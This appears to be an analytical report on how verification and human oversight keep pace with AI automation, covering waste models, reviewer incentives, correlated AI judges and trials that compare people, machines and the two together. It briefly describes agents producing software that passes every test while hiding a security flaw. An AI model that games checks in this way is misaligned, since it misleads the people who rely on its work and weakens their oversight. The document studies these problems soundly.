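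Growth in computing makes every task cheaper to automate. Verification depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly, so more tasks end up in the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues track this with the "measurability gap", the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. In an invented example, agents are affordable for 50 per cent of tasks, people can afford to verify 60 per cent, and 40 per cent are in both groups. The gap is −10 points, and agents can do 10 per cent of tasks without affordable checks. If agents become affordable for 90 per cent of tasks and the overlap grows to 55 per cent, while people can still verify only 60 per cent, the gap rises to 30 points and the share without affordable checks rises to 35 per cent.

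Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms into using agents for these tasks anyway, particularly where the firms would bear little of the cost of a failure. They measure the resulting waste as

waste = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × volume of agents' work

where alignment is the extent to which agents pursue what people intended. With 1,000 units of work, alignment of 0.9 and 60 per cent verified, 40 units are wasted. With 10,000 units and 30 per cent verified, 700 are. In the "hollow economy", measured output soars while a growing part of it is of this kind, such as software that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw.

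In the "augmented economy", verification grows along with automation. Monitoring tools shorten feedback time, simulated practice builds checkers' experience, and liability rules give firms a reason to spend more on verification by making them pay for failures. Work becomes a "sandwich" in which people set the intent, machines execute, and people verify the result and answer for it. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* reports that Catalini doubts that calls to limit AI to augmenting people will survive competitive pressure, and would rather build verification into how firms use AI.

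How alarming the result is depends heavily on how Catalini and colleagues define verification. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a programmer writes an automatic test, they reclassify it as execution. Automation therefore cannot make human verification abundant, because whatever machines take over no longer counts as verification. Under this definition, humans will always have something left to verify, but it may be a large or a very small part of the work.

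Their production formula also gives unverified work no value. An accurate report is useful even if nobody checked it, so the formula exaggerates the loss from unchecked work where agents are seldom wrong. The core model takes the verification budget as given, although firms choose it in an extension. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) lets owners choose how much agent capacity and verification to buy, and finds that they do not necessarily buy too little verification. When firms share no risk, welfare could even rise if they all cut back slightly. Society gains from moving a little spending from capacity to verification when there is a common risk. The case for government action is therefore strongest where one firm's unchecked agents endanger others.

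### When volume outruns the checkers

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, works out how quickly the share of checked work falls when volume rises and the number of checkers stays the same:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × (human capacity ÷ human checking needed), up to a maximum of 1

Here m is the share of checking that machines can do at any volume. If m is 20 per cent and people can cover half of the rest, the share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 per cent. If volume doubles, people can cover only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40 per cent. In numbers of reports:

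| | 100 reports | 200 reports | 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by machine | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| Checked by people | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Unchecked | 40 | 120 | 760 |
| Share checked | 60% | 40% | 24% |

Better automatic checking would solve the quality problem if machines could check all the reports that people don't have time to check. With the same staff, machines would have to check 960 of the 1,000 reports. People would still check only 4 per cent, down from 40 per cent, whether or not machines checked the rest.

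The formula does not measure how many errors get through. A reviewer who can tell which reports are risky might catch most of the serious errors while reading few of them. Checking can also become quicker. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era* (2026) points out that every reader who wants to verify a scientific paper has to repeat the work, so small time savings add up. If a clearer layout saved 50 readers ten minutes each, the total would be more than eight hours.

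Gan's model also implies that jobs that are mostly execution lose more work than jobs that are mostly evaluation. Suppose half of evaluation work stays human and machines reduce human execution by 10 per cent. A job that is 60 per cent execution then loses 7.5 per cent of its human labour, and one that is 40 per cent execution loses 5.7 per cent. Gan assumes that some evaluation stays human, on the grounds that people cannot fully delegate certification, liability and ownership of a judgement, but the model does not show that this will remain true.

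More accurate screening can still let through more harmful applications when volume rises. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives an example in which AI triples the number of applications to a review agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. If 1,000 applications used to lead to 20 harmful approvals, a rate of 2 per cent, 3,000 applications at 1 per cent lead to 30. To keep the number at 20, the agency would have to cut its error rate to a third of its old level.

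Useful approvals might triple too, and society could reasonably accept ten more mistakes in exchange. Naito replies that the absolute number of failures is what matters when errors cause severe or irreversible harm. This argument is more convincing for a disaster that affects everyone than for medicines, where rejecting or delaying a good application can also cause deaths.

In Naito's model, submissions can be reviewed properly only if their number multiplied by the review time each needs does not exceed the reviewers' available time. If this load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling review capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Making every reviewer 20 times as productive, equivalent to removing 95 per cent of the load, delays it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth of submissions is more effective, and Naito proposes limiting how many each person can submit.

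The calculation assumes that submissions keep compounding while machine assistance raises reviewers' productivity only once or linearly. If it raised their productivity by over 30 per cent every year, they would never be overloaded. Naito also restricts the argument to fields where anyone can submit, errors do great harm, no mechanical check exists and a person or organisation must answer for the result. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals fit these conditions. A firm reviewing its own agents' work usually does not, because it can ask for fewer reports.

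### Paying people to stay alert

Having enough reviewers does not ensure that they pay attention. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's work on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. As AI makes fewer errors, reviewers gain less from looking for them, and keeping reviewers vigilant costs more.

Suppose that checking an item properly costs a reviewer the equivalent of $1 in effort and always reveals any error. The employer cannot see the effort, so it pays a bonus whenever the final output is correct. If the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time, checking raises the chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $10. The minimum rises to $100 at an error rate of 1 per cent and to $1,000 at 0.1 per cent. The employer pays this on nearly every item, because nearly every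 item is correct.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the required pay grows without limit as errors become rarer. Under rules like the bonus above, it rises at least in proportion to 1 ÷ the error rate. More elaborate rules may slow the rise.

Their solution is to plant errors. If the employer inserts a known error in 5 per cent of items and pays the reviewer $20 for each one corrected, checking earns an average of 0.05 × $20 = $1 per item, however accurate the machine is. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, since a reviewer who can tell which errors are planted can ignore everything else.

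Planted errors keep reviewers motivated, but checking is worthwhile only if it prevents an expected loss greater than its cost. If an error would cost the firm $500, a $1 check makes sense only while the machine is wrong more than once in 500 items. If an error would cost $10 million, the same check makes sense until the error rate falls to one in 10 million. On this reasoning, human checking lasts longest where failures are most expensive, and a cost-cutting firm will abandon it elsewhere even if its reviewers are perfectly diligent.

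Bastani and Cachon expect some firms to delay adopting better AI, some to rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, and some to choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. They see more promise in AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know where to look for errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses between doing a task, delegating it and checking the result, and delegating it without checking. A small change in the worker's or the machine's ability can abruptly change that choice, so workers may suddenly stop checking.

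### If machines can do the checking

All these models treat human checking as expensive, but machines can increasingly evaluate work in addition to producing it. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that high verification costs discourage firms from combining agents' services to get work done, but that this effect should weaken if the costs are high only because nobody has invested in evaluation tools.

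In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) considers what would happen if evaluation became cheap enough to use almost everywhere. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, returns decisions with probabilities attached, in a form other software can act on. Its name refers to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Hill suggests the same might happen with evaluation. A firm that used to check 10 per cent of its transactions could check all of them, and one that used to judge proposals against 3 criteria could apply 20. Hill presents this as a hypothesis, which would fail if firms had little use for more evaluation, or if preparing the evidence and handling the results cost too much.

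Cheap machine evaluation could reduce or increase the checking people do, depending on how many cases the machine refers to them. Suppose a firm has 10,000 transactions and its staff check 1,000. If a machine checks all 10,000 and refers 3 per cent to staff, they have 300 to check. If it refers 15 per cent, they have 1,500.

Machine checkers are already fairly accurate on some kinds of work. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes Sauron, a system that checks whether agents have done what a task required. It looks up evidence about what the agent did and what changed as a result. When Sauron used GPT-5.6 Sol, 94 per cent of its positive verdicts were correct, and it identified 97 per cent of the successful attempts. It cost 23 per cent less than the best existing alternative. A checker that read only the agent's final answer was much less accurate.

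Machine checking adds its own cost, however. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that when a coding agent verified its own work at every step, the total cost was 3.0 to 3.9 times that of working without verification. Checking only selected steps cost much less. Even at 3.9 times, the machine's cost may still be small compared with a programmer's wage.

The main objection to automated evaluation is that machine checkers may make the same mistakes as the machines they check, and as one another. Catalini and colleagues call AI verification of AI a false-confidence trap. In their model, it makes verification look cheap but makes agents drift faster from what people intended. They assume that the penalty for shared errors is large but do not estimate it.

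There is direct evidence that the errors overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models answered 1,000 questions about how one statement relates to another, for instance whether it contradicts it. If their errors had been independent, all nine should have been wrong together less than once. It happened 51 times. The effective number of independent judges is

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

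where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With 9 judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. If further judges were correlated to the same degree, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

A more varied panel helps only partly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, even when they all agreed. Two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. Changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the starting point did not remove the shared errors.

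These results show that adding more language models is a poor way to gain certainty, but not that people would check better. Human experts with the same training and assumptions also make correlated mistakes, so a fair comparison would give people the same test. The results also apply less to automatic checks that use evidence from outside the models, such as running a program or looking up whether a payment arrived, because that evidence can expose an error all the models share.

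Naito also objects that someone must verify the verifier, and that the chain must end with a human reviewer if a person is accountable. But that reviewer need not inspect every item. A random sample of 1,000 verdicts estimates a checker's error rate about equally well whether the checker has judged a hundred thousand items or a million, so sampling can keep human effort nearly constant as volume grows. It is a weak safeguard against a rare catastrophe, which a sample will probably miss.

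Hill distinguishes evaluation from organisational judgement (deciding which considerations matter) and authorisation (deciding whether the grounds are good enough to commit the organisation). A machine can check whether an investment meets a required rate of return without settling whether that is the right test. If a summary omits an important caveat, repeatedly evaluating the summary will not reveal the omission. If evaluation becomes abundant, the bottleneck may therefore move to choosing criteria, preserving evidence or deciding which warnings deserve attention.

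Hill leaves open whether people will keep these functions, since automated systems may set some of the criteria themselves. Even where a manager keeps formal responsibility, software may act alone whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold. Whoever chooses that threshold decides which cases the manager sees.

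## Experiments comparing people, machines and the two together

Many trials only compare people working alone with people paired with AI. Such a trial can show that AI helps doctors, but not whether patients would have done better if the doctors had left the machine's answer unchanged. To measure how much performance would drop without the person, researchers also need to test the machine alone.

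### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put accuracy, error rates and quality ratings on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. A g of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

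On average, the human–AI pairs beat people working alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the machine. On decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the pairs fell 0.27 short. On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they were 0.19 ahead. That gain rests on only 34 of the 370 comparisons and may be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

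Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks combine parts that need insight with routine filling-in, so the person and the machine can each do the parts they are better at. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

The results also depended heavily on who was stronger to begin with. Where people alone beat the machine, the pair beat both by 0.46. Where the machine was better, the pair trailed it by 0.54. One of the pooled studies gave people the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

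| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Pair | Removal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 17 points |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to ignore the AI. People judging the hotel reviews were right only 55 per cent of the time, so they had little basis for overruling it. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right, tasks will move from the first row to the second as models improve, even if people remain as good at them as before.

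### The same comparison with language models

Few of the systems in the 2024 analysis were language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 it covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier set. People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.53, but worse by 0.35 than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Leaving out the experiments with the most unusual results reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

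The estimated loss rests on only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the others did not test the machine alone. The baseline is also harsher than the choice a manager faces, because the analysts pick the winner after seeing the scores, while a manager has to choose in advance. When the person and the machine are close, luck helps decide which one wins, and this biases the baseline upwards. The bias should be small where one side is much better, as the machine was with the hotel reviews.

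The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take months to publish, so it probably contains few experiments with the newest models. Those models are stronger on their own, which makes a loss from pairing them with people more likely, judging by the 2024 pattern.

### How a reviewer can lower the score

Suppose a machine answers 100 questions and gets 95 right. A reviewer changes ten answers, fixing three wrong ones and spoiling seven right ones. The pair scores 95 + 3 − 7 = 91. The reviewer has caught most of the machine's mistakes and still made the result worse. In general,

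pair's accuracy = A + f × (1 − A) − s × A

where A is the machine's accuracy, f is the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes and s is the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Here f is 3 ÷ 5 = 60 per cent and s is 7 ÷ 95 = 7.4 per cent. The table shows what happens if the machine improves and the reviewer stays the same.

| Machine alone | Fixed | Spoiled | Pair | Highest s at which review does no harm |
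|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | 5.9 | 86.1 | 15% |
| 90 | 6 | 6.6 | 89.4 | 6.7% |
| 95 | 3 | 7 | 91 | 3.2% |
| 99 | 0.6 | 7.3 | 92.3 | 0.6% |

The pair improves in every row, which is what the reviewer would notice. But above about 89 per cent accuracy, the machine does better alone. At 99 per cent, a perfect reviewer could add only one percentage point, while a careless one could still subtract dozens.

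In practice f and s would change too. Reviewers may change a good machine's answers less often, which lowers both, and they may also miss the errors that remain. The formula also counts every answer equally, though three fixes that each prevent a death would outweigh seven unnecessary blood tests.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answers of an AI system called CORA, with the passages it had drawn on, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, and 37 of the 46 improved.

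The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent. The physicians' final answers were right in 31 cases where CORA was wrong, and wrong in 67 where CORA was right. They were therefore right in 608 cases (644 + 31 − 67), or 82.6 per cent, which makes the removal loss about −5 points. In 61 of the 67 cases where only CORA was right, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not switch to the right one.

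The physicians were right in some cases that CORA got wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right in 692 cases, or 94 per cent. Doctors also failed to use much of the good advice they received in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), which reports that individual doctors corrected only 35 to 47 per cent of their initial errors after seeing the AI's suggestions.

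CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers. With GPT-5 instead, it scored 93 per cent on the larger set of questions from which the trial drew its sample, which would have left physicians less to fix.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from a good classifier

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked more closely at the mistakes experts make when using good advice. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients under four conditions: the image alone, or the image with an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers scored the readings against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI was an image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays, not a language model, and it was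 more accurate than 78 per cent of the participants.

Radiologists who saw the AI's estimates moved their own 18 per cent closer to the AI's, but they were no more accurate on average and slightly slower. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 per cent. The AI's estimates had almost no average effect on accuracy because they improved it when they clearly indicated that a disease was absent and reduced it when they were uncertain.

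Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists weighted the AI's evidence at only about a quarter of its face value and their own at 88 per cent. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

When the AI put the probability of disease between 20 and 60 per cent, participants raised their own estimates on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and suspects disease, and the AI puts the probability at 30 per cent. The radiologist has already counted the shadow, so the AI's low estimate should be reassuring. However, it can look like a second reason for suspicion if it is higher than the rate among patients in general.

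Autor and Manyika blame the tool more than the doctors. The tool gave a number without reasons, so a radiologist who disagreed could only choose between its estimate and their own. Two colleagues who disagree can discuss why, and may arrive at a diagnosis that neither had considered.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines what happens as machines improve if people double-count the information they share with the machine. If people combined their own information with the machine's perfectly, AI alone would never be the best choice, because the person would always contribute something new. But if they double-count the shared information, the machine does better alone than with the person once it is capable enough. If they share a lot of information, this happens as soon as the machine is better than the person.

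The first result depends on the person having information that the machine lacks. In the radiology experiment, that information was the clinical history, which is hard to obtain for training an AI because of logistics and privacy law. But much of a clinical history is text and numbers, which a language model can read if it has access to the record.

### Doctors working with language models

In 2024, Goh and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a median score of 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit to doctors from using GPT-4. According to *Perspectives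 on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case and the others took 565, a difference that may also be due to chance.

Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts, clung to their first impressions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted them. The trial did not test any of these explanations.

A second trial by Goh and colleagues, in 2025, had a better result. In it, 92 doctors worked through five cases about managing a patient's care. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that using GPT-4 brought a gain of 6.5 percentage points and took about two extra minutes per case. But *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the doctors with GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

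Pooling such trials supports few firm conclusions so far. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies published by June 2025, but only two supplied combined scores for diagnosis and management. Together, those two showed a gain of 4.9 points, but the plausible range for a new setting ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested AI alone, the human–AI pair did not always beat it.

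AI working alone has kept improving. In a study of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital, OpenAI's o1 model made the right diagnosis at triage 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 55 per cent for doctors, according to Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study*. With more information, o1 was right 82 per cent of the time and doctors 70 to 79 per cent. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) that the AI would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

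In October 2026 Microsoft announced a system more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). Comparing doctors with a machine can't show what the two would score together, but it suggests that the machine's score is now harder for a pair to beat than it was in the GPT-4 trials.

### Better interfaces and training

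One reply to these results is that the doctors had a poor method of working with the machine. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested a better one with 70 doctors, using written cases and a scoring scheme from the 2024 trial. They set up a version of GPT-4 to produce its own assessment of a case, list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticise both. One group of doctors saw the AI's assessment before answering, while the other answered first and then consulted it.

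Doctors scored 75 per cent with conventional references, 85 per cent when the AI answered before them and 82 per cent when it answered after them. These gains are much larger than the two points in the 2024 trial, so the interface may have a large effect, although the model, the doctors and the instructions also differed. The AI alone scored 90 per cent according to the paper's abstract and 87 per cent according to its results section. Neither workflow's score differed significantly from the AI's, but only 30 AI answers were graded, so the trial could easily have missed a small difference in either direction. It is therefore weak evidence that the doctors neither improved nor worsened the AI's performance.

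The AI's analysis wasn't always independent, either. In the group that answered first, doctors pasted in their own answers along with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it sometimes didn't, which would make its second opinion less informative than it appeared.

Showing sources, another common proposal, had mixed results in the CORA trial. When physicians thought that a cited passage supported CORA's answer, they adopted correct advice in 77 per cent of the cases where they had been wrong, against 34 per cent when they saw no support. But when wrong advice seemed well supported, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, against 23 of 25 when no passage seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomise the quality of the citations,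 so the citations may not have caused the difference.

Training might help people learn when to trust the machine. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most gave participants few chances to learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. Human–AI pairs performed somewhat better in studies that gave such feedback. This evidence is tentative, and those studies may have differed from the others in other ways.

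Instruction alone has a weaker record. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment read about the AI's performance, saw 50 example X-rays with its output and had to pass a comprehension test, yet on average they gained nothing from the AI. Chanda and colleagues cite another study in which flawed suggestions from a language model made doctors less accurate even after AI-literacy training. People may need to learn more about their own accuracy than about AI. A follow-up that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more from the AI.

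### Splitting the cases

A hospital or firm can divide cases between a person and a machine instead of having them work on every case together. Suppose a machine has high confidence in 80 of 100 cases and gets 79 of them right. It has low confidence in the other 20 and gets 12 right, for a total of 91. A person would get 72 of the first group and 16 of the second right, for a total of 88. If the machine decides the 80 and the person decides the 20, they get 79 + 16 = 95 right, more than either would alone, and the person reads only a fifth of the cases.

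Giving a person the cases the machine is unsure about works because nobody overrules the machine where it is strong. It also requires the machine's confidence to be a good guide to its accuracy. If the person gets 16 of the 20 unsure cases right and the next version of the machine gets 17, handing over all 20 no longer helps, and a manager would need to find a smaller group of cases where people are still better.

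Agarwal and colleagues used their radiology data to calculate the best division of work for one condition, airspace opacity, assigning each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs enough, radiologists should take part in 51 per cent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. Compared with having an unaided radiologist read every case, this second division would reduce the harm from wrong decisions and save about $4.90 of the $10 that each reading costs. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI.

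That was a calculation from experimental data, not a trial of the policy. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) went further with an online fact-checking experiment. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide where it was confident and sent the uncertain claims to people, along with its predictions. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the claims this way.

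In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) also used their first results to predict how well policies they had not yet tried would perform in a second round, and the predictions were accurate. Their preregistered plan for that round called for 2,000 participants to judge eight claims under each condition.

The meta-analyses also offer evidence, though weaker, that dividing a task between people and machines improves results. In the 2024 set, only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to each in advance. Their average gain over the better of people or machines alone was 0.22, but the margin of error included a sizeable loss. In the 2026 set, dividing the work was associated with better results on both measures. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they tested many factors at once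 and the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

When either the person or the machine decides each case alone, the two are no longer collaborating, but the person can still be valuable. In the invented example, dividing the cases between them scores four more than using the machine alone.

### What short experiments leave out

The CORA session took 20 to 30 minutes, and Everett and colleagues' session took an hour. People who use a system every day for a year might learn where it tends to fail, or might lose the skill they need to notice when it does. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their estimates don't support firm conclusions about learning, skill retention or the performance of whole organisations.

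The experiments also keep the job the same, whereas a hospital with a reliable diagnostic system might change it by having doctors see more patients, spend longer with each one or order different tests. Electricity raised factory output most after owners rearranged their factories around it, so a trial of new motors in the old layout would not have shown that larger gain.

The label "AI alone" is also slightly misleading, because these experiments removed the doctor only from the final diagnosis, not people from the whole process. Before the model received a written case, somebody had examined the patient, asked about symptoms and decided what to record. Even the emergency-room study, which used real records, gave the model text that hospital staff had written.

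Longer trials would have a different problem, because models go out of date quickly. Everett and colleagues enrolled their doctors between December 2024 and January 2025 and tested a version of GPT-4 that hospitals would have little reason to choose now. If a five-year trial used one model, the model would be out of date before the trial ended. If the trial replaced the model every few months, the effects of experience would be hard to separate from those of better software. Repeating short experiments with successive models would at least show whether the removal loss is shrinking. AutoAnalysis searches for new papers on a schedule and could track this, but only if more experimenters test the machine alone.

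## Fields in which machines caught up with people

Chess players have worked with computers for almost 30 years, long enough to show how the human partner's role changes as the machine improves, which an hour-long experiment can't do. Forecasters and mathematicians have gone through a similar change much faster.

### Chess

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. In June 1998, in León, Spain, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played six games in which each could consult a chess engine, a program that searches for the best move. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

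The result suggests that engines narrowed the gap between two players. No engine played alone, so the result does not show whether either player improved on the engine.

The "freestyle" tournaments of the 2000s came closer to testing that, because people, engines and any mixture of the two could enter. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the 2005 tournament with three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov reports that teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest engines playing alone. These engines included Hydra, a chess supercomputer that had beaten the grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½, also in 2005.

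Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good method of working with the machine could beat a strong player with a worse method. Writers on AI have since repeated this as if it were a law, though the famous example is a single tournament. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) provides better evidence for part of this claim. It compared ordinary tournaments with ones that allowed engines, and found that skill at working with engines was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill. The people who improved on the engine's play did so with a new skill, such as knowing which positions the engine should examine more deeply.

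Another popular figure is much weaker evidence. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* in 2014 that "centaurs" (teams of people and engines) won 53 games in that year's Freestyle Battle, and engines alone won 42. These totals don't show which side was stronger without the number of games each played. If centaurs had played 600 games and engines 400, engines would have won a higher share of their games, 10.5 per cent against 8.8.

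In 2014, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, played two games against the engine Stockfish with help from Rybka 3, an engine from 2008, and drew one and lost one. Two games are weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the idea that a grandmaster could no longer make up for six years of progress in engines. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned only by playing against itself, beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. By then, engine builders no longer needed human chess knowledge beyond the rules.

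If people still add anything to engines, it should show in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation lets them use engines. Nearly every game in recent world championship finals has been drawn. Either the players no longer add anything, or the engines may now play so well that almost nothing is left to add. Suppose an engine alone would draw 98 games out of 100 against such opponents and lose 2, for a score of 49. A human partner who prevented both losses would raise the score to 50, so the removal loss would be at most one point unless the partner could also find ways to win.

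Correspondence finals can't show which explanation is right, because no engine enters alone for comparison. We can therefore only roughly date when people stopped adding strength to engines. They still did in 2005, eight years after Deep Blue's victory, but the evidence that they still did by 2014 is weak. The advantage probably lasted longest in slow games, where a person had time to direct the engine's search.

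### Forecasting

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. By spring 2026 the lead had almost disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points for questions from May to August, which is a statistical tie.

The scores are logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question,

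lead = 100 × ln(professionals' probability ÷ bots' probability)

where each probability is the one that the team gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave 60 per cent, a lead of 20 points means that the professionals gave about 73 per cent. A lead of 0.26 means that they gave 60.2.

Professionals can still be useful when a machine matches their accuracy, because two equally good forecasters who make different mistakes can do better together. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi and colleagues (2024) compared their system, a human crowd and a weighted average of the two using the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, on which lower is better. The system scored 0.179, the crowd scored 0.149, and an average that gave the crowd four times the system's weight scored 0.146. Leaving out the people would have worsened the combined score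 by 0.033, and leaving out the system would have worsened it by only 0.003.

Those proportions belong to a time when the machine was clearly worse. If a forecaster and a machine are both unbiased and someone combines them with the best possible weights, the person helps as long as

correlation between their errors < machine's typical error ÷ person's typical error

If the machine is typically off by 10 percentage points and the person by 15, the person's input helps as long as the correlation between their errors is below 0.67. If the machine's error falls to 5 points, the correlation has to be below 0.33. People and machines that read the same news will probably make many of the same mistakes, so human input could stop helping well before the machine is perfect.

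Averaging also avoids the problem of people overruling good advice. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, let 991 people consult a language model while they forecast, and their accuracy improved by 24 to 28 per cent over a control group with a weaker model. This comparison doesn't show whether people using the model forecast better than the model alone. The Metaculus comparison sets professionals against bots, so it doesn't show how a mixed team would score. The test that matters now would add professionals to the 2026 bots and compare the result with the bots alone.

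### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

In December 2025 Google DeepMind tried its research system Aletheia on 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of the 200 answers that researchers could clearly evaluate, only 6.5 per cent were useful, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*. People wrote the final version of every paper from the wider project, on the grounds that whoever signs a paper is responsible for it. On 25 November 2026 Google published six papers by a newer system, Cogentic. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people contributed nothing to them after the initial prompt.

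People had more to do in three of that autumn's most famous results:

| | Minimum spanning trees | Cohen–Lenstra | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took up the problem | Khanna, Putterman and Song | Pagano and Google DeepMind | Alpöge |
| Who had the main ideas | GPT-6.2 Astra | Cogentic | Alpöge set the direction; Claude produced much of the argument |
| Who or what checked the proof | The three authors | AI reviewers, then proof-checking software | Proof-checking software, run by many people |
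| Who explained it | The three authors | Pagano, with Aletheia 2 | Rubinstein and others, still at work |

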